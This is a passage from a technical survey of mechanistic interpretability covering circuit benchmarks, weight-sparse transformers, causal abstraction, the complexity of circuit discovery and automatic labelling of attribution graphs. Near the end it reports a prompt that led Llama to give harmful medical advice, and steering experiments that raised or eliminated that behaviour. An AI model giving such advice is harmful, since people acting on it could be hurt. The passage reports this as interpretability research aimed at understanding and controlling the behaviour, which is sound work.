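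But this correct circuit does badly on a standard test of faithfulness. When Gupta and colleagues set each component outside the circuit to its average activation, almost none of the outputs came within 0.05 of the original ones. About 84% came within 0.25, a wide margin because the outputs range from 0 to 1. The team points out that averaging many components at once can put a network into a state it never normally reaches. Training had also swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so several of them could still matter together. For later models, the team swapped random groups of unassigned components to discourage them from acting as backups.

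The built-in circuits used as the answer key may not be entirely accurate either. Setting one unassigned head to zero changed the running-fraction model's output in about 42% of cases, though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### How search methods score

When a network's circuit is known, researchers can measure how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. This frequency, called the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

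On 16 InterpBench models, ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain attribution patching did worst. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching about 91% of the time. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. An earlier comparison, which used mostly human-found circuits, had not shown a clear difference between those two methods.

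The way the networks were made may explain some of this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every swap test on held-out inputs. Plain attribution patching relies on gradients, so it works less well when they are small. A method can therefore fail on a built network for reasons that wouldn't apply to an ordinary one.

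Mueller and colleagues trained another network to contain a known indirect object circuit. Their results let us compare success at finding the right edges in that network with success at matching the behaviour of GPT-2 small on the same task. In the last column, 0 is best.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
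| Attribution patching with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching came closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour but ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. It is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the poor ranking. It also measures each edge alone, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. The AUROC column covers only one network, so the order of the methods could easily change with more. Still, four methods that look almost identical on GPT-2 small differ by up to 0.1 in AUROC on the network whose circuit is known, so close agreement with a model's behaviour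 is weak evidence about which connections it uses.

### Training a model to have few connections

Hand-built networks contain circuits that a person designed, so they can't show what kinds of circuits training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (OpenAI, 2025) let the circuits form during training but severely limited the number of connections.

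The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The optimiser still calculates an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero at one step can become nonzero later. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network.

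Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many dimensions or use more neurons for it than necessary.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. Each node in a circuit is one neuron, one dimension inside an attention head, or one dimension that a layer reads from or writes to, and each edge is one nonzero weight. These nodes are much smaller than the attention heads and whole MLPs used as nodes in most earlier circuits.

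For each task, a pruning algorithm learns a number τ for every node. It keeps the node if τ is positive and otherwise freezes it at its average activation over the training text. The algorithm minimises

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly it favours small circuits. Keeping or dropping a node is all-or-nothing, which gives no gradient to follow, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve as a stand-in. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 86%. After pruning, the team also rescales and shifts the circuit's logits to correct its confidence, and concedes that this step may not be justified in general.

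The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same loss on its training text. This held across the range of target losses. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string, connection by connection

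In the clearest example, the model has to close a string in a line of code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges.

Two neurons in the first MLP process the opening mark. One produces a signal d that is positive for either kind of mark. The other produces a signal t that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses d to decide where to look and t to decide what to copy. What the head is looking for, its query q, is effectively constant, so its output is

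Σₖ αₖ · tₖ, where αₖ = exp(q · dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(q · dⱼ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q · d is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then receives 94% of the attention. Suppose also that t is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 at the other tokens. The head then writes 0.94 for a double mark or −0.94 for a single one, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

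To check the one simplification in this account, the constant query, the researchers fixed the query across all the training text. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Together, the two neurons and the two dimensions in the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that this is few enough for someone to find such a circuit from the weights without having the task in mind. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

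### Counting brackets and tracking variables

The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One part of the model marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages the marks over the text so far. A second head then converts the average into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested. The first two steps use the same algorithm as the running fraction, except that here the model learned it during training.

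Because an average is an unreliable way to count brackets, the researchers predicted two errors. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1. If the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average is also 0.1. The full, unpruned model made both errors. It failed to close long nested lists correctly, and it put two closing brackets on a flat list when a comment earlier in the code contained unmatched opening brackets.

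Dense models of similar ability also lost track of brackets in long lists. This is the paper's best evidence that sparse and dense models may share mechanisms, though the dense models could have made this error for another reason.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The team also removed components that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. It warns that careless use of this technique can hide superposition.

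A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

Here too, the choice of ablation affects which components a search finds. In a version where both prompts in a pair use the same variable name but the name varies across pairs, patching misses the components that copy the name, while mean ablation reveals them. Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test, and the circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which replaces each excluded node with its value on randomly chosen text.

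Interpreting each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked them because they looked simple.

### The cost of sparsity

Removing weights makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting text. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because training has more possible connections to choose from. But the researchers have not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

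Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and they consider training frontier models this way infeasible.

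Finding circuits one task at a time also doesn't reveal what their connections do on other text, because one weight can contribute differently to many circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one by one in OpenAI's coding model, in a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and in the dense model Pythia-70m. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

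### Linking sparse models to dense ones

If frontier models have to be dense, sparse models are useful mainly for understanding dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model. A *bridge* before each attention block and each MLP translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back.

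Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, for making the same predictions as the dense model. Each hybrid switches only once because trying every combination of layers would take too much compute.

The researchers then changed one readable signal in the sparse model and sent the change across the bridge. When they changed the quotation-mark signal from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a signal so that a line beginning with "return" looked like one beginning with "while". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

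These results show that the bridge can find directions in the dense model that have the expected effects, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. Training rewarded the bridge for sending activations that the dense model could use, so some success was likely even if the two models worked differently inside.

Circuits in ordinary models also seem less separate from the rest of the network. In most of the main InterpBench models, swapping a component in the circuit nearly always changes the answer, and swapping one outside it almost never does. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, swapping a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, not counting the first MLP. The team suggests that the circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

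The sixteenfold difference in circuit size might arise because a dense model spreads the same steps as a sparse one over more components, or because it uses different steps. A method that fails to recover a running fraction from two components has a serious problem, unless the failure comes from something peculiar to the test network. But recovering the fraction doesn't show that the method would work when thousands of computations share the same neurons.

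Gao and colleagues propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which patterns to look for in larger ones. They also suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. Even if this works, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need automated help to understand them. They also acknowledge that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

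## Theory: whether a behaviour has one correct circuit

InterpBench and similar tests count only the program that someone built into a network as correct. But a second program may describe the same network equally well, and a search method that found it would lose points without having made a mistake. Whether this can happen depends on the criteria a program must meet to explain a network.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

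Many researchers answer this with causal abstraction. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it for causal models in general, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. A neural network is one such model, and an algorithm is another with far fewer variables. A researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. The algorithm explains the network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching changes in the network.

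The standard change is an *interchange intervention*, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. As *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, the result is the model's output for the base, except that the chosen variables take the values they would have had on the source. If h is the part of the network N that corresponds to the variable v in the algorithm A, the requirement is

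N(base, with h from the source) = A(base, with v from the source)

for every pair of inputs. The left-hand side is ordinary activation patching. The right-hand side adds a prediction of the exact answer that each patch should produce.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a task that makes a convenient example. The input has four items, and the answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. One algorithm for this works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With letters standing for the items, an interchange test might go like this:

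| Run | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source: D E F F | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the first result from the source | no | no | yes |

The researcher runs the network on the base, replaces the activations thought to hold the first result with those from the source, and checks whether the answer becomes yes. The test is demanding because the network answers no to both original inputs, so copying either answer would fail.

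The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general statement of the theory by Geiger and colleagues, uses this share to measure approximate abstraction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the practical aim for large language models.

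### Several explanations for one network

A very small network can already have more than one explanation. Suppose an invented network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

p = a + b

q = max(0, a + b − 1)

The network answers yes if p − 2q is above ½, which happens when exactly one input is 1. One explanation is that p means "at least one input is 1", q means "both inputs are 1", and the network answers yes if p holds and q doesn't. The table lists every combination of p and q that swaps can produce. The second, fourth and fifth occur only with a swap.

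| p | q | p − 2q | Network's answer | "At least one, and not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

The explanation passes every test, but so do two others. In one, p is the *number* of inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 from that number when both are on. The other treats p and q together as a single variable, the count of inputs that are on, and has the network check whether it equals 1.

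The tests do rule out some explanations. For example, this network's hidden layer can't be computing the answer by checking for "a but not b" and for "b but not a", because p and q have the same values in both cases.

Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that many algorithms can fit the same network. A single algorithm can also fit several different parts of a network perfectly. There may be several circuits to choose from even before anyone interprets one. In the earlier example with two interchangeable inputs, ACDC could return either of two perfectly faithful circuits.

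### When the mapping does the work

In the small network, each variable had its own neuron. In real networks a variable may be spread over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues developed a method called distributed alignment search, which learns where the variable is. It trains an *alignment map*, φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as an equal number of new variables. Each swap then takes three steps:

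1. Apply φ to the layer's activations on the base and on the source.
2. Copy the chosen new variables from the source into the base.
3. Convert the result back into activations with the inverse of φ, and let the rest of the network run.

Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. In the original method, φ was linear and rotated the axes used to read the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if it can be any reversible function.

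They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, provided a few conditions hold. The possible inputs have to be countable, as texts are. Each layer has to keep all the information about the input, and it must be possible to produce any output by choosing that layer's activations. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The proof covers the swaps that researchers use, whose values come from running real inputs.

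Roughly, this is because φ can compute the algorithm itself. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated φ can recover the input from the activations and calculate any variable in the algorithm. After the swap, the inverse of φ can produce activations that lead to the required answer. The small network above doesn't meet the conditions, because its hidden layer doesn't preserve which input was on. Sutter and colleagues argue that transformers nearly meet them, and prove that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep all the information about the input.

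The theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, so the team also tried to learn one. On the matching-pairs task, they trained a three-layer network until it was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the accuracy of the "compare both pairs" algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the two results. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and the pattern disappeared. Non-linear maps reached over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

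Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the indirect object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models learn the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. A perfect score in such an experiment therefore need not reflect anything the model has learned.

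The learned maps had limits. An algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer from there stayed at about 50% on the matching-pairs task, apparently because the maps weren't powerful enough. On the indirect object task, the non-linear map failed when the test set used different names from the training set.

The theorem is the biggest problem for searches that train a flexible mapping to pass the same kind of test that is later used as evidence. It is less of a problem for experiments like the one on Claude's answer about Dallas, where the researchers chose the labels and groups of features before measuring any effects and didn't train a mapping to turn the answer into "Sacramento".

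### Whether the explanation has to be unique

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable if networks store information along directions, as much interpretability research assumes, but several studies have found concepts stored in other ways. Linear maps would miss those concepts, while unrestricted maps would find almost anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

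Their own results tend to favour linear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the indirect object task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's. A powerful non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout, even before training. The researchers admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

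Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, counting the complexity of both the algorithm and the mapping. A one-line algorithm is no longer simple if it needs an eight-layer network to connect it to the activations. But this requires deciding how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They proposed several ways to measure a probe's complexity or its capacity to memorise but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled the question.

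More tests can rule out some explanations without an agreed measure of simplicity. Testing on new names exposed the mapping that had memorised its training data, and running the same search on an untrained network shows how high a mapping can score when the network has learned nothing. In the small network, comparing the value of p − 2q instead of the yes-or-no answer would distinguish the first two explanations. If p meant only "at least one input is on", changing p from 1 to 2 shouldn't matter, but it raises p − 2q from 1 to 2.

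Researchers can also accept several explanations. Some are compatible because they describe the same computation at different levels of detail. On the matching-pairs task, a network that works out both results before comparing them also fits an algorithm that works out the first result and then does everything else in a single step. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may be content with any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

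This last reply seems right, but it doesn't mean that every explanation that passes the tests is acceptable. If two explanations predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run, at most one can be right about the result. Uniqueness matters much less once they agree on every intervention that could affect a decision about the model.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if researchers agreed on which tests a circuit must pass, finding one might take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, restated common questions about circuits as precise computational problems and worked out how hard each is for an MLP, with every neuron as a separate unit. In one of these problems, we have a network M, an input x and a limit u, and have to find a set of neurons C that reproduces the output by itself:

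C(x) = M(x), with at most u neurons in C

Checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the network, but even a network of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ subsets that could be candidates. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this search problem is NP-complete, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

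Their results for circuits tested on given inputs include the following:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which few neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete |
| Which few neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete |
| Which few neurons, patched from one input into others, carry its output across? | NP-complete |
| How many circuits reproduce the output? | #P-complete, the counterpart for counting problems |
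| Which neurons fire on one set of inputs and not on another? | polynomial time |

The last row is close to what automatic labels describe. So in this formal setting, it is easy to find neurons by when they fire but hard to find small groups by what they do. The counting result matters for uniqueness because, although one can list every working circuit in a tiny network, there is probably no efficient general way even to count them in a large one.

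The first problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, because checking even one candidate may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallower or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. The results are about MLPs, but they also apply to searches for neuron circuits in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs.

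### What the hardness results assume

All of this depends on conjectures, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs, found by their AI models, that a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of short logical conditions, grows exponentially in the worst case. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that beats this limit, and the proof-checking software Lean confirmed it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis.

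P versus NP is still open (*Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Eurasia Review, 2026), so NP-completeness is still good evidence that a problem has no efficient general solution. The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues generally assume either P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1], not the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The finding that shallow networks don't make the search easy relies on FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting the hypothesis would remove one reason to believe this conjecture without disproving it. The theorem about alignment maps doesn't depend on any of these conjectures.

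### Why a search can still succeed

If P and NP differ, NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast for every network, input and size limit, but not one that works well on the networks people care about. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. They still conclude that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

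Other NP-complete problems give some grounds for optimism. Eurasia Review describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the shortest possible length. They didn't prove that his route was the shortest until May 2004, and the whole computation would have taken one computer about 85 years. Circuit searches may be able to borrow similar techniques. Every NP-complete problem can be translated into a problem about satisfying logical conditions, and programs for solving those often work well in practice.

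A weaker goal is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though it may include others that aren't needed. Researchers can easily find one for a given input by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one removed. The resulting circuit reproduces the output and needs that neuron to do so.

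ACDC works in a similar way, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones in general. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that published GPT-2 circuits contain many unneeded edges, although people found those circuits by hand. Testing parts one at a time can also miss a pair that cancels out. If one neuron adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing either changes the output, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

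Some checks are feasible if they cover only a few components. Testing whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of 10 suspected backup neurons takes at most 1,024 runs per input, however large the network is. The number of runs doubles with every neuron or head added, so the same check is impractical for all 26 heads of the indirect object circuit.

The search for the shortest route through Sweden also produced a proven limit on how much shorter the route could be. ACDC and attribution patching don't provide such a limit, so a researcher who uses them to find a faithful circuit can't tell whether a much smaller one exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with automated circuit discovery that has provable guarantees.

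## Automatic labelling of traced circuits

Even a search that always found the smallest circuit would return only a list of components and the strengths of their connections. Someone would still have to work out what the components do. With attribution graphs, people have done this by hand, sorting the nodes into groups called supernodes and naming each group. Three recent systems automate both steps.

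### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

*ADAG* automates the labelling of neuron graphs traced in Llama 3.1 8B. People who label such graphs by hand mostly look at the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and the tokens that its output weights directly promote. Arora and colleagues call this a *locality bias*, because it assumes that a neuron can be explained by what happens at the token where it fires. For example, a neuron that counted sentences would look like one that only detects full stops, because its effect comes many tokens later.

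ADAG instead gives each neuron an *attribution profile* on each prompt, made up of two lists of numbers. Let f be the neuron's activation, xᵢ the starting vector of input token i, and yⱼ the logit of a possible next token j. The lists are

input attribution = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, for every input token i

output contribution = f · ∂yⱼ/∂f, for every candidate next token j

The gradients cover all the routes through the layers in between, in a version of the model that is linear on that prompt and has frozen attention patterns. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 4, of which 3 traces back to "Dallas" and 1 to "state". Those are its input attributions. If raising the activation by 1 would raise the logit of "Austin" by 0.5, the neuron's output contribution to "Austin" is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

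The researchers picked 128 random neurons from each layer and traced their strongest activations on web text back to earlier tokens. The previous eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. The researchers also measured how much every neuron contributed to the correct next token at each position in 100 documents. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier token than the one where the model made its prediction. A description based only on the token where a neuron fires can therefore miss much of what activates the neuron and much of its effect.

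The profiles leave out the marker at the start of the text, which attention heads often attend to when no other token is relevant. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to this marker, so the profile of a neuron in these layers may cover less than half of the calculated attribution.

ADAG then compares neurons in pairs. Let a be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input attributions and c that of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. On one prompt, the similarity of the two neurons is the harmonic mean

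s = 2ac / (a + c)

Unless both a and c are high, s is low. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5 but s is 0.18. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push the answer in opposite directions have an s of 0, which keeps them from cancelling each other out in one supernode. The final similarity is the average of s over all the prompts on which both neurons appear.

Spectral clustering turns these similarities into supernodes. With the similarities in a matrix S, and each neuron's total similarity to the others on the diagonal of a matrix D, it computes

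L = I − D^(−1/2) · S · D^(−1/2)

The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the resulting points into k groups. On questions about state capitals with k set to 64, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had wholly opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% of pairs when the team ran k-means directly on the profiles. But the groups were loose, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

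The researchers set k by hand, using 64 for capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for arithmetic. The method does not indicate how many parts a circuit has, and a different k could merge two steps of a computation or split one.

Comparing profiles can also miss a step in a circuit, whatever the value of k. Suppose a Dallas neuron affects the output only through a Texas neuron, and the Texas neuron has no other input. Both neurons then trace back to the same token and affect the output by the same route. Their profiles point in exactly the same directions, so their similarity is 1, even though one neuron causes the other to fire. More prompts about Texan cities would not lower this score, because ADAG averages only over prompts on which both neurons appear. Real neurons have many inputs and outputs, so the match would rarely be perfect. Still, on the Dallas prompt ADAG produced a single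 supernode labelled "Dallas Texas", while the hand-labelled circuits have separate groups for the city and the state.

### How good the labels are

ADAG describes each supernode's inputs and outputs separately, using an explainer and a simulator as OpenAI did for single neurons. For inputs, it uses small models that Transluce trained for this purpose. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the supernode's contribution to each candidate next token, on a scale from −10 to 10, and writes a description. The same model then acts as the simulator. Both kinds of description get a correlation score. A larger model condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words, such as "not[southern capitals]" for a supernode that suppresses something.

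Arora and colleagues also asked an expert to describe eight supernodes that people had already picked out in the Dallas circuit, using the same evidence as the language model. For inputs, the language model's descriptions scored 0.774 on average and the expert's scored 0.779. For outputs, the averages were 0.812 and 0.648. The comparison is biased towards the language model because its scores are for the best of 20 descriptions, as judged by the same simulator. Even so, the large gap on outputs suggests that people find it hard to summarise long lists of promoted and suppressed tokens, and that software can do this for them.

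The team then ran the whole system on the capitals questions and tested the supernodes by setting their neurons to zero. For the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the supernode "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%. Removing "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" to 98.4%. These results fit the labels and agree with the circuit people had traced by hand.

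Most of the other supernodes had little effect on the answer. Of the 25 that the team tested on this prompt, 22 left "Austin" between 94% and 98.4% when removed. Several had labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo". A reader of the automatic graph would still have to decide which supernodes to ignore.

A label can also be badly misleading. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, removing a supernode labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues describe the supernode as a broad one for capitals, but someone with only the label would have expected it to matter for Sacramento and Salem.

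The supernodes for arithmetic looked plausible, but changing them one at a time did not confirm their role. The team traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which took about six hours on four GPUs. For 18 + 24, one supernode, labelled "sums near 42", was active mainly on sums around 40 or 140. This fits earlier evidence that Llama adds by combining many rough rules. But the top answer stayed at 42 when the team switched off or doubled any one of more than 50 supernodes. The rules may be redundant, in which case a test would have to change several supernodes together.

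The most practical test concerned harmful medical advice. Earlier work at Transluce had found a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give such advice, along with 150 variants that did so at very different rates. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 supernodes, and the researchers steered each one while Llama answered the original prompt. Without steering, Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off one supernode raised this to 88%, and doubling another raised it to 90%. Switching off either of two others reduced it to zero.

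So the supernodes contained neurons that strongly affect the behaviour, but their labels were a less reliable guide to the direction of the effect. Doubling a supernode labelled "safety refusal trigger" should have made harmful answers rarer, but it raised their share to 66%. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but it was one of the two changes that eliminated them. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, and some of the steering made more answers incoherent, but these differences are too large for chance alone to explain.

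### Asking a language model to sort the features

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried the simplest approach they could think of. They traced graphs in Gemma 2 2B using transcoders and had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens that it promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorted the descriptions into supernodes in three phases:

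1. *Discover*: the model receives the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. *Assign*: it receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and puts each into an existing group, leaves it out or, rarely, starts a new group.
3. *Refine*: it merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that seem misplaced.

The model also has the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens throughout. It is instructed to distinguish features for a concept from features that promote the word for it, such as "Austin" from "say Austin". Labelling a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and labelling a graph of about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

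The team compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and had to find the one feature that belonged to the supernode. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups, 83% for automatic groups built from the 100 most influential features, and 22% for random groups. In another test, which used texts that activate the features, human and automatic groups both scored about 82%.

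The first test favors the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing written descriptions, and the test measures how well those descriptions fit together. A person may group two features with dissimilar descriptions because they have the same function on this prompt, as when people grouped features for different spellings of "Digital" that all supplied the letter D. Such a group could score worse even if it is more useful.

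Checking for a known intermediate step is a better test. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The system produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Switching off these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on questions that Gemma had originally answered wrongly.

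However, GPT-5 mini has already learned that Dallas is in Texas, and its instructions are to preserve intermediate reasoning steps, so it could predict a Texas supernode before reading any descriptions. This doesn't undermine the result for capitals, because the interventions show that the features it chose matter. But the result doesn't show how well the system would perform on a mechanism that the annotating model could not guess from the question.

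Models can add by combining a pathway for the rough size of the sum with one for its last digit, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. Patel and colleagues ran their system on about 200 additions and had a language model classify the resulting 1,885 labels. About 65% described surface tokens, such as "plus signs", and 29% described the output of some number. Only 12 labels, less than 1%, described any arithmetic mechanism. Yet these supernodes scored 87% on the test of picking out a member feature, where guessing gives 10%. A high score on that test therefore shows that the members of a group resemble one another, but does not show whether the group explains the computation.

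The researchers also applied the system to Gemma's own neurons on the same questions about capitals. It placed only 22% of neurons in supernodes, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it found a supernode for Vermont among the features but none among the neurons. Neuron circuits can be about as small as feature circuits, but on this evidence the neurons are harder to label from the texts that activate them.

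Automatic labelling allows searches that nobody would attempt by hand. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another model rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten. They thought two were worth describing. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Supernodes about rivers and streams were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and a longer continuation named a fork of the Flathead River. This may be another case of planning ahead, a hypothesis that steering experiments like those on rhymes could test.

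### Labelling features by their response to new prompts

A feature's top activations often come from texts that have little to do with the prompt under study. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) instead look at how the feature responds to a few closely related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes roughly five of these probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The software records where each feature fires on each probe, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

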